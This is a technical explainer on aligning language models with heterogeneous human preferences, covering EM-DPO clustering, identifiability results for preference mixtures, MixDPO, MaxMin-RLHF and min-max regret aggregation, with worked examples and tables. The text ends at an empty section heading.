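Suppose EM-DPO has correctly learned both groups' rewards in the three-response example. An annotator who prefers B to A has a 10% probability of belonging to group 1, and that probability falls to about 0.1% if the annotator also prefers C to B. Without a KL penalty, policy 1 always answers A, which group 1 values at 10, and policy 2 always answers C, which group 2 values at 4. If everyone gets their own group's policy, the average reward is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 4 = 8.2, compared with 7.0 for the best single policy.

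That gain requires knowing which policy to give each user. The γ values cover only the people who labelled the training data. Developers could ask a new user for a few comparisons and apply the E-step formula to them, or they could merge the policies into one that serves everybody.

### The starting point

The listing of EM-DPO starts with K identical copies of the reference model and equal shares. Taken literally, this would produce K copies of an ordinary DPO model, identical apart from random variation in training. Identical policies predict every choice equally well, so γ is 1/K for everyone and all the policies train on the same weighted data.

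Chidambaram and colleagues start EM from the assignments of k-means, a simple method that places each data point in the cluster with the nearest centre, so the policies already differ from one another in the first round. They acknowledge that EM is still sensitive to the initial guess and can converge to a saddle point instead of the best solution. They suggest that annotators' demographics or a language model acting as a judge might give a better start, and they leave open whether EM is stable with large language models.

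### Recovering four countries from simulated choices

Chidambaram and colleagues tested the clustering on GlobalOpinionQA, a dataset of national polling results on subjects such as politics, religion and economics. They simulated annotators from Britain (15%), Indonesia (20%), Mexico (30%) and Pakistan (35%). Each annotator answered a question by drawing at random from their country's distribution of answers. For example, a Mexican annotator had an 84% chance of supporting the use of the army against drug traffickers, a 13% chance of opposing it and a 3% chance of declining to answer. The researchers then picked one of the other options at random as the rejected response.

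The training set had 1,500 simulated users with 32 questions each, or 48,000 comparisons, and the test set had 400 users. GPT-4 wrote ten rephrasings of every question, making eleven versions with the original. Eight versions went into training and the other three into validation and testing, so the test uses the same questions with new wordings and new simulated users. The base model was Mistral 7B, which has about 7 billion parameters, and EM ran for five iterations.

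The researchers compared EM-DPO with three alternatives. Ordinary DPO trains one policy on all the data. The k-means baseline averages the text embeddings of each user's preferred responses, clusters users by these averages, and runs DPO on each cluster. The "true label" baseline uses the country labels to train a separate DPO policy for each country. For each country, the researchers report the results of each method's best policy. Reward margin is the average difference in implicit reward between the preferred and rejected responses, and accuracy is the share of pairs in which the preferred response has the higher implicit reward.

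| Margin / accuracy | Britain | Indonesia | Mexico | Pakistan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 0.61 / 68.1% | 1.14 / 73.2% | 1.19 / 75.4% | 1.19 / 75.4% |
| K-means, then DPO | 0.75 / 70.2% | 1.23 / 71.8% | 1.31 / 74.7% | 1.16 / 76.5% |
| EM-DPO | 0.85 / 71.0% | 1.47 / 71.5% | 1.56 / 74.7% | 1.62 / 76.7% |
| True country labels | 0.73 / 70.3% | 1.30 / 74.0% | 1.23 / 73.8% | 1.18 / 77.9% |

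EM-DPO has the largest margin in every country. Its average margin is 1.38, about a third higher than ordinary DPO's 1.03. Average accuracy across the countries hardly differs, at 73.5% for EM-DPO, 73.0% for ordinary DPO and 74.0% with true labels. EM-DPO's accuracy is 2.9 percentage points higher than ordinary DPO's in Britain, the smallest group, but 1.7 points lower in Indonesia. The listed settings include 256 evaluation examples. If each accuracy was measured on that many, its standard error is nearly three points, so these accuracy differences could easily be due to chance.

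Larger margins without higher accuracy are weak evidence of better policies. In the Mexican example, "support" beats "oppose" in 87% of the comparisons between them, which corresponds to a true reward gap of 1.87. A model that learned twice that gap would double its margin and keep the same accuracy, but it would predict the choices worse because it would assign "support" a 98% probability of winning.

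EM-DPO's policies have higher margins than the true-label policies, which Chidambaram and colleagues take as a sign that EM-DPO can find structure within the countries. But the simulation draws each answer independently from a national distribution, so no country contains consistent subgroups. A difference in training could also explain the higher margins. The settings are one epoch of training and five EM iterations, so if the policies carry over from one iteration to the next, they pass over the data up to five times.

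The comparison also somewhat favours EM-DPO because it has four policies to choose from for each country, while ordinary DPO has one and the k-means baseline, according to the appendix, has two. The results don't show how often γ put annotators from the same country in the same group, which would test the clustering more directly.

The simulated annotators also match the model's assumptions unusually well. There are exactly four types, the prompts are random, and the choices follow Bradley-Terry exactly. If options a and b have national shares p_a and p_b, a wins comparisons between them with probability p_a/(p_a + p_b), which equals σ(log p_a − log p_b). Real annotators' opinions are correlated, for example on religion and family law, and people from the same country differ from one another in consistent ways. The experiment shows that the algorithm can run on a 7-billion-parameter model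 and produce specialised policies when its assumptions hold, but not that it would find meaningful groups among real annotators.

### Choosing the number of groups

Nobody knows the right K in advance, so Chidambaram and colleagues treat it as a setting to tune. They propose collecting extensive preferences from a small, diverse set of people as validation data, training with several values of K, and comparing the margins on that data. In their experiments, the margins peaked at K = 4 or rose only slightly beyond it, while accuracy showed no trend. The pattern held for validation data from each group, and they concluded that the choice of K doesn't depend on who is in the validation set.

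For GlobalOpinionQA, the procedure selected K = 4, which matches the number of countries. It also selected four for the second dataset, which was built to compare two-way with three-way choices and contains three simulated personalities. The selected K is therefore better understood as a useful number of policies than as an estimate of how many groups exist.

Memory use grows in proportion to the number of groups, K, and computation grows at least as fast because more groups may need more iterations to converge. Chidambaram and colleagues report that one DPO run took about 15 minutes on average on eight H100 GPUs. Training four policies over five iterations would take 20 runs, or about five hours if done one after another. Developers can also train the separate policies in parallel. They can have the policies share some parameters, but then they have to train them jointly.

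### Mixture methods without annotator identities

Other methods also assume a mixture of reward functions but don't track who made each comparison. Shen, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *MiCRo*, train a set of reward models and a router, a small network that decides how much weight each reward model gets. The predicted probability of a choice is

Σ_k f_k(x) σ(r_k(x, y_w) − r_k(x, y_l)),

where the weights f_k(x) depend on the prompt. The reward models are small: each is a single linear layer, or head, on top of a frozen 3-billion-parameter reward model. This makes additional groups much cheaper than in EM-DPO, but the output is a reward model, and developers still need a further step to train or steer a policy with it.

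In a second stage, MiCRo adjusts the router using a few comparisons with a description of what the user wants, such as clear instructions or scientific rigour. For each comparison, the target weight of head k is proportional to its old weight times P_k^(1/τ), where P_k is the probability the head assigned to the observed choice. With τ = 1, this would be the E-step of EM-DPO for a single comparison. Shen and colleagues set τ to 0.001 or lower, which gives practically all the weight to the head that predicted the choice best. The router then learns to predict these weights from the prompt and the description.

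The researchers tested MiCRo on two datasets in which each pair has ratings on several criteria. They removed the criterion labels and mixed the pairs together, so the hidden groups are criteria such as humour or factual accuracy, not groups of people. On RPR, the dataset with nine criteria, a single reward model agreed with the preference labels 65.9% of the time on average. On scientific rigour it agreed only 33.3% of the time, which is worse than guessing. When the researchers picked the best of MiCRo's ten heads for each criterion, the average was 92.1%. When the router chose the weights, after training on 50 described examples per criterion, the average was 82.2%.

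The drop from 92.1% to 82.2% shows that finding specialised components is easier than knowing which one to use. This also matters for the GlobalOpinionQA results, which also use the best policy for each country. MiCRo's advantage on RPR shrank when the training data came from a different source, a large general preference dataset. It scored 81.1%, and the single reward model scored 80.0%.

Shen and colleagues found that too few heads clearly reduced performance, but too many did little harm in the first stage because redundant heads received low weights. More heads did, however, make the router harder to train and increase its need for described examples. They suggest merging heads whose predictions are highly correlated.

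*Mix- and MoE-DPO* (Bohne, Polak and colleagues, 2025) is closer to EM-DPO because it trains policies, which it calls experts, without separate reward models. It infers the expert for each comparison separately. In the E-step example, this would give the annotator's three comparisons probabilities of 0.73, 0.64 and 0.55 for group 1. EM-DPO combines the three comparisons because one person made them, and gives each a weight of 0.85. Mix-DPO uses the same expert weights for every prompt, while MoE-DPO ("mixture of experts") uses a gating network to set them based on the prompt.

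Bohne and colleagues first trained GPT-2, a small model from 2019, to write film reviews, with preferences based on positive sentiment, informativeness and grammar. The three experts were output heads on a shared model. The heads' inferred probabilities, each averaged over the data for the corresponding criterion, started at one third and ended at about 0.31, 0.34 and 0.35. These changes are very small, though the researchers describe them as clear specialisation. The mixture scored higher than ordinary DPO in sentiment (0.654 compared with 0.610) and grammar (0.241 compared with 0.216), but lower in informativeness (0.326 compared with 0.363). Fixing all the weights at one third gave almost the same scores as learning them.

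Mix-DPO's formulas may be part of the reason. Mix-DPO trains expert k on an adjusted reward, r_k − log(q_k/w_k), where w_k is the expert's weight and q_k is w_k exp(r_k) divided by the sum of that expression over all experts. This simplifies to log Σ_l w_l exp(r_l), which is the same for every expert. Experts that start from the same reference model would therefore all have the same optimal policy. In the three-response example, with weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the adjusted reward is 9.6 for A, 6.7 for B and 3.1 for C, so both experts would answer A.

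MoE-DPO did better in a test that mixed film reviews with book reviews. Sentiment scores rose from 0.603 to 0.639 for films and from 0.648 to 0.734 for books. In this test, the right expert can be identified from the prompt at least sometimes, since the gating network's initial classifier told film prompts from book prompts with about 65% accuracy. That isn't possible when two people ask the same question but want different answers. Bohne and colleagues note that the gating network could also use information about the user, but they didn't test this.

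## What comparison data can reveal about hidden groups

EM-DPO looks for groups whose policies predict the annotators' choices. This can work only if different groups would make different choices. A model of the population is identifiable if no two different populations would produce the same data, however much researchers collect. Without identifiability, neither more data nor a better algorithm can determine which population produced the data. Even with it, a realistic dataset may be too small, or the algorithm may fail to find the answer.

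If everyone has the same reward function and chains of comparisons connect all the responses, the comparisons determine each response's reward up to an added constant. *ResponseRank* (2025) calls this a classical result. With hidden groups, researchers must also work out how large each group is and how the groups' rewards differ.

### One comparison per person

Chidambaram and colleagues study the problem assuming a linear reward. Each response has a list of features, ψ(x, y), such as informativeness and style, and each person has a taste vector c with a weight for every feature. The person's reward is the weighted sum c · ψ(x, y). The features are known and the same for everyone. They aim to recover the distribution of c across the population.

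One binary comparison per person can't always do this, even with infinitely many people. Suppose half the population has taste vector c and the other half has −c. If the first half's reward gap between two responses is g, the second half's gap is −g, and the share of votes for the first response is

½σ(g) + ½σ(−g) = ½,

because σ(−g) = 1 − σ(g). Every vote is tied, whatever the prompt and the responses. The votes would also be tied if everyone were indifferent, or if both halves felt twice as strongly, so the data can't distinguish these populations.

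If part of a population is split equally between people with taste c and people with taste −c, it produces the same vote shares as an equal number of indifferent people. The conflict between the two halves can therefore go unnoticed even when the population as a whole has clear preferences.

A Taylor expansion shows which information is missing. If two responses differ by a small amount s in one feature, the share of votes for the response with more of it is

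½ + s E[c]/4 − s³ E[c³]/48 + …,

where E is the average over people and c is their weight on that feature. Only odd powers of c appear. The average of c² would separate an evenly divided population from an indifferent one, but it never enters the formula.

### How special the tied vote is

An exactly even split between exactly opposite tastes is unusual. *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) covers two groups with any rewards, linear or not. It proves that anonymous pairwise votes on at least five items determine both groups' rewards and shares, apart from a set of exceptions with measure zero. Rewards and shares picked at random from a continuous range would have zero probability of being an exception. This property is called generic identifiability. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) contrasts it with strict identifiability,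 which allows no exceptions and which Bradley-Terry mixtures don't have.

Counting equations suggests why the theorem needs five items. With n items, each of the two groups has n − 1 free rewards, and the relative size of the groups is one more unknown, which makes 2n − 1 in total. The votes on each pair of items give one equation, so there are n(n − 1)/2 equations. Four items give six equations for seven unknowns, while five give ten for nine. Having enough equations doesn't prove that the solution is unique, so Zhang and colleagues used algebraic geometry and checked a concrete case by computer.

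The worked example has only three responses, so there are three votes and five unknowns. The following two populations produce the same votes to within a tenth of a percentage point: 68.1% for A over B, 70.5% for A over C and 77.6% for B over C.

| | Share | Response A | Response B | Response C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example, group 1 | 70% | 10 | 7 | 2 |
| Worked example, group 2 | 30% | 0 | 3 | 4 |
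| Alternative, group 1 | 60% | 6.35 | 3.30 | 0 |
| Alternative, group 2 | 40% | 0 | 0.99 | 1.02 |

In the alternative population, the minority is larger and barely distinguishes between B and C. Preference datasets for language models often have just one pair of responses per prompt, fewer than in this example. A method can then find groups only by assuming that rewards carry over from one prompt to another.

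Generic identifiability is also less reassuring with finite data. If 51% of people prefer one response by 2 reward units and 49% prefer the other by 2, the vote is 50.8% to 49.2%. Researchers would need about 17,000 votes on that pair to tell the result from a tie with reasonable confidence, and even then they couldn't tell it from a slight preference that everyone shares.

### A choice among three responses

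Chidambaram and colleagues propose asking each person to choose the best of three responses instead of the better of two. The Bradley-Terry model extends to this case by making the probability of choosing y proportional to exp(r(x, y)).

Suppose half of the people value three responses at 2, 0 and −2, and the other half value them at −2, 0 and 2. Every pairwise vote is 50/50, as it would be in an indifferent population. In a three-way choice, however, both halves pick the middle response with probability

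1 / (e² + 1 + e⁻²) = 0.117.

The middle response gets about 12% of the choices, while each of the others gets 44%. In an indifferent population, all three would get 33%. The middle response ties its pairwise votes because half the people prefer it to the first response and the other half prefer it to the last, but hardly anyone likes it best. With 100 people, the difference between 12 and 33 choices is too large to be chance. The size of the drop also shows how strongly people disagree. With smaller rewards of 1, 0 and −1, the middle response would get 24%.

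The Taylor expansion now contains the missing term. If one response has a small amount s of a feature and the other two have none, its share of the choices is

⅓ + 2s E[c]/9 + s² E[c²]/27 + ….

The coefficient of s² is proportional to 1 − 2p, where p is the response's share when all the options are equally good. It is zero for two options, where p is one half, but not for three.

Three-way choices also distinguish the two populations in the table above. Response B would get about 11% of the choices in the worked example and 19% in the alternative.

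Results from a single trio can still mislead. A population that unanimously values the outer responses at 1.33 and the middle one at 0 would also split 44/12/44. Pairwise votes would rule out unanimity, because this population would choose the first response over the middle one 79% of the time. Assuming a linear reward with one feature, taking the values 1, 0 and −1, would also rule it out, since no weight on that feature makes both ends better than the middle. To recover the groups from three-way choices alone, researchers therefore need assumptions about rewards and enough variety in the responses.

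### When three options are enough

Fox, Kim and colleagues (2012), in *The random coefficients logit model is identified*, proved a general theorem of this kind. Economists use the model to study how consumers with different tastes choose among products. Chidambaram and colleagues apply the theorem to language models, with responses in place of products. If rewards are linear, one choice per person from infinitely many people determines the whole distribution of c, under four conditions:

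- **Very strong tastes are rare enough.** The averages of the powers of the size of c must be finite and must not grow too quickly (the Carleman condition). Together they then determine the distribution. Normal, uniform and exponential distributions meet this condition, and so does any finite number of groups.
- **The responses vary in every direction.** Their features must cover a region around zero. If every informative response were also equally stylish, choices could not separate a taste for information from a taste for style. Fox and colleagues need only small variations, whereas related proofs needed some features to take extreme values.
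- **People's tastes don't affect what they see.** Neither the prompts nor the responses may depend on who is choosing. Data from a system that already tailors its answers to the user would break this condition.
- **Each choice has at least three options.** People only have to name their favourite and don't need to rank the rest.

The second condition matters because comparisons among three options can't always distinguish one population from another. *Learning Mixed Multinomial Logit Model from Ordinal Data* (2014) gives an example with four items and two different populations, each split evenly between two groups, that produce identical results in every three-way comparison. Zhang and colleagues show that, for two groups and at least four items, such cases are again exceptions of measure zero.

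EM-DPO needs little change to use three-way choices. Under each group's policy, the probability of the observed choice becomes

exp(implicit reward of the chosen response) / (sum of the same expression over all the options).

With two options, this is the formula used earlier. The algorithm works with any reward function, but the theorem covers only linear rewards with known features. Chidambaram and colleagues leave open whether the theorem extends to more general rewards.

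### Several comparisons from the same person

Researchers can also collect more binary comparisons from each person. Under the linear reward, the log-odds that a person chooses one response over another equal c multiplied by the difference between the responses' features. Each pair therefore gives one linear equation for c. With two features, if someone picks a response with one extra unit of the first feature 73% of the time, the weight of that feature is 1. If adding a unit of both features leaves the person indifferent, the weight of the second is −1.

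With d features, this takes at least d pairs with linearly independent feature differences. In practice it takes more, because a single choice doesn't reveal a probability. Chidambaram and colleagues point out that realistic reward models have so many features that the number of comparisons needed per person soon becomes impractical. A linear reward on top of Mistral 7B's internal representation of a text would have 4,096 weights, while the simulated annotators in the GlobalOpinionQA experiment answered 32 questions each.

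Finding the distribution of tastes takes much less data than measuring each person's c. Chidambaram and colleagues say that no finite number of binary comparisons per person is enough to find it, but their proof covers only one comparison per person. Two are enough to tell whether the population in the proof's example is divided because, as with the 60/40 population discussed earlier, someone who judges the same pair twice repeats the first choice more often if it is.

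The expansion shows that this is not a peculiarity of the example. If one person judges two pairs that each differ by s in the same feature, the probability of choosing the response with more of it both times is

¼ + s E[c]/4 + s² E[c²]/16 + ….

Multiplying two odd terms gives the even powers that are missing from a single comparison. So two linked binary comparisons per person also determine the distribution of c, provided the theorem's other conditions hold.

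Practical algorithms also exist for linked comparisons. *Learning Mixed Multinomial Logit Model from Ordinal Data* uses several comparisons per person to estimate each group's pairwise vote shares, then fits rewards to those shares. If the groups are distinct enough, the number of samples the algorithm needs grows only polynomially with the number of items and groups. A developer who can record annotator identifiers therefore has an alternative to three-way questions.

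### A test with opposed personalities

Chidambaram and colleagues tested three-way choices on MPI, a dataset of 990 phrases such as "act wild and crazy". Each phrase has a score of −1, 0 or +1 on one of five personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. They simulated three types of user with these weights on the traits:

- P1 = (3, 0, 2, 0, −2.5), 30% of users
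- P2 = (−3, 0, −2, 0, 2.5), 30% of users
- P3 = (0, 2, 0, 2, 0), 40% of users

A user's reward for a phrase is the weighted sum of the phrase's trait scores. Each user saw one of 50 wordings of an instruction to pick the phrase that best matched their personality, and chose once from two or three phrases.

P1 and P2 have opposite rewards (P2 = −P1) and each make up 30% of users, so their votes cancel out in binary comparisons. A phrase's vote share is 0.3 + 0.4σ(g), where g is P3's reward gap. The share would be the same if 60% of users were indifferent, so binary data can reveal P3's tastes but not the conflict between P1 and P2.

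The table gives the reward margin and accuracy of each method's best policy for each type, with the same baselines as in the GlobalOpinionQA experiment.

| Margin / accuracy | P1 | P2 | P3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 0.03 / 53.2% | 0.02 / 51.2% | 0.23 / 66.6% |
| K-means, two options | 0.22 / 54.4% | 0.22 / 54.7% | 0.55 / 58.4% |
| K-means, three options | 0.25 / 56.0% | 0.26 / 56.2% | 0.69 / 59.1% |
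| EM-DPO, two options | 0.12 / 51.5% | 0.13 / 55.0% | 0.59 / 65.1% |
| EM-DPO, three options | 0.15 / 58.4% | 0.42 / 58.4% | 0.73 / 63.4% |
| True labels | 0.98 / 76.0% | 1.23 / 77.3% | 0.70 / 71.0% |

A third option raised EM-DPO's accuracy for both opposed types, as the theory predicts. Chidambaram and colleagues conclude that EM-DPO with three options performs best on both measures, but K-means has a larger margin for P1, and both ordinary DPO and EM-DPO with two options are more accurate for P3.

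No method came close to the accuracy of training on true labels. EM-DPO's accuracy averaged 57.2% across the three types with two options and 60.1% with three, compared with 74.8% for true labels. Part of that gap may come from the amount of data, since the paper describes the true-label models as trained on large data. If each accuracy was measured on the 256 evaluation examples in the listed settings, even the largest gain from a third option, 6.9 percentage points for P1, is only about 1.6 standard errors.

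The experiment also can't isolate the effect of identifiability. A choice from three phrases contains more information than a choice from two, because it shows that the chosen phrase was preferred to two others. K-means improved with three options too, although it doesn't fit a mixture model to the choices. The trait scores take only three values, so the data don't strictly meet the theorem's condition on variation.

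### Response times

How long people take to choose can supply some of the information missing from binary comparisons. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) uses the drift-diffusion model, a standard account of quick decisions in psychology, in which a person accumulates noisy evidence about two options. The running total starts at zero and drifts at an average rate v, equal to the first option's utility for that person minus the second's. The person chooses the first option if the total reaches b and the second if it reaches −b.

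The probability of choosing the first option is σ(2bv), so without the response times the model reduces to Bradley-Terry. The times help reveal the size of v, because people decide faster when they care more. With b = 1, a person with a reward gap of 2 takes 0.76 time units on average, while an indifferent person takes 1. A population divided equally between gaps of 2 and −2 would split every vote evenly, as an indifferent population would, but it would take about a quarter less time to answer.

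Echenique and colleagues estimate the average of v. Anonymous choices alone can't determine this average, as *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* also shows. They score each choice +1 or −1, multiply it by a weight that depends on the response time, and average the results. When b = 1, the weight is about 3 for a response time of 0.25 time units, 1 for 0.5 and 0.16 for 1. If b is known, the estimate is unbiased for any distribution of preferences. If b is unknown but the same for everyone, they estimate it from how rare very fast answers are. The resulting estimate of the average still converges to the true value with one choice per person.

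In simulations, a Bradley-Terry fit stopped improving as the data grew, while the error of the response-time estimate kept falling. The researchers also reanalysed 13,793 choices by 98 people between a smaller payment today and a larger one later. They estimated each person's preferences separately, averaged them, and then tried to recover the direction of that average from anonymous samples. With 5,000 choices, the response-time estimate had a cosine similarity of about 0.998 with the average, compared with 0.993 to 0.994 for Bradley-Terry. These correspond to angular errors of roughly 3.6 and 6.5 degrees. The gain is consistent but small, because Bradley-Terry was already close.

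Neither test involved language models, and standard preference datasets don't record response times. Reading two long answers takes time whatever the reader prefers, so the times would need a correction for length. The method also relies on everyone having the same b, but a cautious person takes longer than a hasty one with the same preferences. Finally, the method does not assign anyone to a group. Under the model, choices and times together determine the full distribution of v for a given pair, because the times reveal its size and the choices reveal its likely sign. But Echenique and colleagues construct an estimator only for the population's average preference.

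### Modelling how strongly people prefer

Imai, Heydari and colleagues (2026), in *MixDPO*, collect no extra information but change the model of choice. Ordinary DPO multiplies the difference between two log-ratios, Δ, by a fixed β. MixDPO treats β as a random strength of preference and learns its distribution along with the policy. The loss for each comparison is

−log E_β[σ(βΔ)].

One version uses a log-normal distribution for β and approximates the average with 16 random samples per update. The other uses a gamma distribution, which gives an exact formula for the average. Training took about 2% longer than ordinary DPO with the log-normal version and 10% longer with the gamma version.

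In both versions β is always positive, so people can differ in how strongly they prefer a response but not in which one they prefer. If the population is evenly split between two responses, the best fit is Δ = 0, as in ordinary DPO. Imai and colleagues acknowledge this restriction and say they model disagreement about the strength of a shared notion of quality.

The researchers trained two small models on three preference datasets. PRISM and Community Alignment have diverse annotators and value-laden prompts, while Anthropic HH contains helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. GPT-4 Turbo compared the trained models' answers with those of the supervised fine-tuned model on 425 test prompts per dataset. The table gives the win rates.

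| Dataset and model | DPO | MixDPO, log-normal | MixDPO, gamma |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, Pythia-2.8B | 51.1% | 59.6% | 62.3% |
| PRISM, Llama-3.2-1B | 65.0% | 67.6% | 67.9% |
| Community Alignment, Pythia-2.8B | 35.9% | 41.2% | 47.6% |
| Community Alignment, Llama-3.2-1B | 70.7% | 70.8% | 67.5% |
| Anthropic HH, Pythia-2.8B | 69.3% | 71.7% | 58.2% |
| Anthropic HH, Llama-3.2-1B | 71.6% | 73.8% | 54.9% |

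The log-normal version of MixDPO matched or beat DPO in every case. The gamma version gained 12 percentage points in its best case but lost 11 and 17 points on Anthropic HH, so the claim that MixDPO does not reduce overall performance holds only for the log-normal version.

Imai and colleagues also interpret the learned variance of β as a measure of how much preferences differ within a dataset. The variance fell quickly on Anthropic HH and stayed higher on the other two datasets, which fits what they know about the annotators. However, vote shares on separate pairs can't determine this variance. If 88% of people choose one response, a fixed β of 1 with Δ = 2 fits that share, but a population split evenly between β = 0.5 and β = 1.5 fits it equally well with Δ = 2.56. The learned variance therefore depends partly on the assumed distribution and on how the network generalises across prompts.

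## Merging group policies into one by minimising the largest regret

EM-DPO produces one policy per latent group, but developers have no way to choose between them for a user whose group they don't know. Chidambaram and colleagues therefore add a step, min-max regret aggregation (MMRA), that combines them into a single policy for all users.

### Regret and the objective

Let r_k be the reward of group k and π_k the policy that is best for that group. The group's regret under some other policy π is

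R_k(π) = E_{π_k}[r_k(x, y)] − E_π[r_k(x, y)],

where the subscript shows which policy writes the responses. This is the expected reward the group loses when π answers instead of π_k. Min-max regret picks the policy whose largest regret is smallest. The idea is older than language models: according to *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026), researchers have used it widely in decision support. With the usual penalty for leaving the reference model, the objective is

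min over π, max over w, of Σ_k w_k ( [R_k(π)]⁺ + β KL(π ‖ π_SFT) ).

The group weights w_k are non-negative and sum to one, and [t]⁺ means t if t is positive and zero otherwise. Maximising over w puts all the weight on the group with the largest regret. The KL penalty is the same for every group, so the objective is the largest regret plus that penalty.

The objective uses the positive part of regret because regret can be negative. The policy π_k maximises reward minus the penalty, so a policy that moves further from the reference model can get more reward than π_k. In the worked example with β = 1 and a reference model that gives each response a probability of one third, group 1's best policy answers A 95% of the time and gets an average reward of 9.86. A policy that always answers A gets 10, so group 1's regret is −0.14. The objective counts this as zero, so pushing every group's regret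 below zero doesn't improve it.

### The example under three rules

Without a penalty, group 1 can get at most 10 (from A) and group 2 at most 4 (from C). The regrets are:

| | Response A | Response B | Response C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 0 | 3 | 8 |
| Group 2 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

A policy that answers B with probability b and A otherwise has a regret of 3b for group 1 and 4 − 3b for group 2. Both regrets are 2 when b = 2/3. No policy can bring the larger regret below 2, because the larger of two numbers is at least their average, and every policy's average regret is at least 2. The unweighted average of the two groups' regrets is 2 for A, 2 for B and 4 for C.

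Max-min reward gives a different policy. If the policy answers B with probability b and C otherwise, the groups' rewards are 2 + 5b and 4 − b. The smaller reward is highest when the two are equal, at b = 1/3.

| Rule | Policy | Rewards (groups 1, 2) | Regrets (groups 1, 2) | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average reward | always A | 10, 0 | 0, 4 | 7.0 |
| Min-max regret | 1/3 A, 2/3 B | 8, 2 | 2, 2 | 6.2 |
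| Max-min reward | 1/3 B, 2/3 C | 3.67, 3.67 | 6.33, 0.33 | 3.67 |

Group 2 can't get a reward above 4 whatever the model does. Compared with min-max regret, max-min reward lowers group 1's reward by 4.33, towards that level, and raises group 2's by 1.67. The two rules differ here only because the policy can randomise. If the model had to give the same response every time, both would pick B.

Cai, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens*, remark that methods of this kind depend strongly on the welfare function their designers choose, as the table shows on a small scale. The rules are still related, because each policy in the table maximises some weighted average of the groups' rewards. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the best response is A. With equal weights, A and B tie at 5 and C gets 3, so the min-max regret policy is optimal. With weights of 1/6 and 5/6,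 B and C tie at 3.67 and A gets 1.67, so the max-min policy is optimal. Min-max regret therefore maximises a weighted average too, but its weights result from the calculation and depend on the rewards. When responses tie, the weights alone don't determine how often to give each one, so min-max regret sets the frequencies by equalising the groups' regrets.

### MaxMin-RLHF

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) introduced max-min reward to this literature in *MaxMin-RLHF*. They start from what they call an impossibility result. They define a group's alignment gap as the value of the RLHF objective under the group's own best policy minus its value under the policy from ordinary RLHF, both computed with the group's reward. This gap is a regret that includes the KL penalty. For linear rewards, they prove that the gap has a positive lower bound, which rises as the group's preferences become more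 distinctive and as its share of the population falls.

The theorem shows that one reward model can't serve such a group perfectly, but not that a shared policy trained another way could. In the worked example, every policy leaves some group with a regret of at least 2, including any policy MaxMin-RLHF could produce. The case for max-min reward therefore has to depend on the merits of the rule itself, which Chakraborty and colleagues take from the egalitarian principle that society should maximise the utility of whoever has least.

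Their algorithm first learns a reward model for each group, using EM with hard clustering. Then, at each step of policy training, it finds the group with the lowest expected reward under the current policy and makes a PPO update to increase that reward.

The main experiment used the language model Tulu2-7B, with GPT-4 in place of human annotators. In each of three datasets, half of the 60 simulated users followed one preference prompt and half followed another. EM with two reward models sorted all the users into the correct groups after four iterations. To show what happens to a minority, the researchers also trained single reward models on unbalanced data. With equal groups, the single model predicted group A's choices 66.8% of the time and group B's 70.4%. When group A was ten times as large, the figures were 71.6% for group A and 42.0% for group B, which is worse than chance.

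They then trained policies and had GPT-4 compare the answers with those of the original Tulu2-7B, judging by each group's preferences. The win rates were:

| Training | 1A | 1B | 2A | 2B | 3A | 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaxMin-RLHF | 57.5% | 60.0% | 54.5% | 56.0% | 57.8% | 55.6% |
| Single reward, equal groups | 56.0% | 52.0% | 53.7% | 54.0% | 55.9% | 52.6% |
| Single reward, group A ten times larger | 55.1% | 45.1% | 54.0% | 46.0% | 56.0% | 45.0% |

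The gap between the top and bottom rows is large for group B, but the EM step had evenly balanced users to learn from. The middle row is the fairer comparison, and against it MaxMin-RLHF gains 8 points for one group and between 0.8 and 3 points for the other five. The evaluation used 50 prompts, so the standard error of each win rate is about 7 points. All six gains are positive, but most are too small to be strong evidence individually.

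### Why regret suits DPO

DPO produces a policy for each group without ever stating the group's reward. The policy's implicit reward equals the group's reward up to β log Z_k(x), a constant for each prompt. Both expectations in the regret run over the same prompts, so the constant appears in both and cancels:

R_k(π) = E_{π_k}[β log(π_k/π_SFT)] − E_π[β log(π_k/π_SFT)].

Developers can estimate every term on the right-hand side by sampling responses and computing their probabilities. Max-min reward uses E_π[r_k] by itself, so the constant remains. Because the constant differs between groups, it can determine which group counts as worst off.

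*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) calls Z(x) intractable, but being able to compute it wouldn't solve the problem, because comparisons don't determine the level of a reward. The reward models in MaxMin-RLHF output definite numbers, but their levels are arbitrary too. The earlier objection therefore applies to this method as well, since adding 10 to all of group 2's rewards changes what max-min reward picks.

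*Robust Active Preference Elicitation* (2020) compared the two rules as ways of choosing which questions to ask people. Each did better by its own criterion, but regret took more computation, which was an argument against it before language models. With DPO policies, regret is the only one of the two that developers can calculate.

### What the rule still assumes

Regret doesn't depend on the arbitrary zero point of each group's rewards, but it still depends on their arbitrary unit. Min-max regret treats a loss of 2 as equally bad for both groups. If group 2 merely chose more consistently, making its fitted rewards five times as large, as in the earlier example, the solution would move from 1/3 A and 2/3 B to 4/5 B and 1/5 C.

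Group size does not affect which policy min-max regret selects. If group 2 made up 1% of the population instead of 30%, the rule would select the same policy, with an average reward of 7.94, whereas always answering A would average 9.9. Some people will see this as the purpose of the rule. Ignoring group size is riskier when an algorithm has inferred the groups, because a small cluster that reflects noise in the labels can affect the merged policy as much as a real group with millions of members. Chidambaram and colleagues derive the objective on the assumption that EM-DPO has found the right groups and the best policy for each, and errors in either carry over into the regrets.

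The min-max solution also depends on responses that nobody would use. If we add a response D worth −20 to group 1 and 5 to group 2, none of the three rules ever gives it, but the most group 2 can get is now 5, so its regret rises by 1 for A, B and C. The min-max solution becomes 1/6 A and 5/6 B, while the other two rules' solutions don't change. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* makes the related point that a bound on regret for one set of available policies doesn't generally carry over to another set. For a language model, the available policies depend on β and on what the reference model can write.

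### Three algorithms

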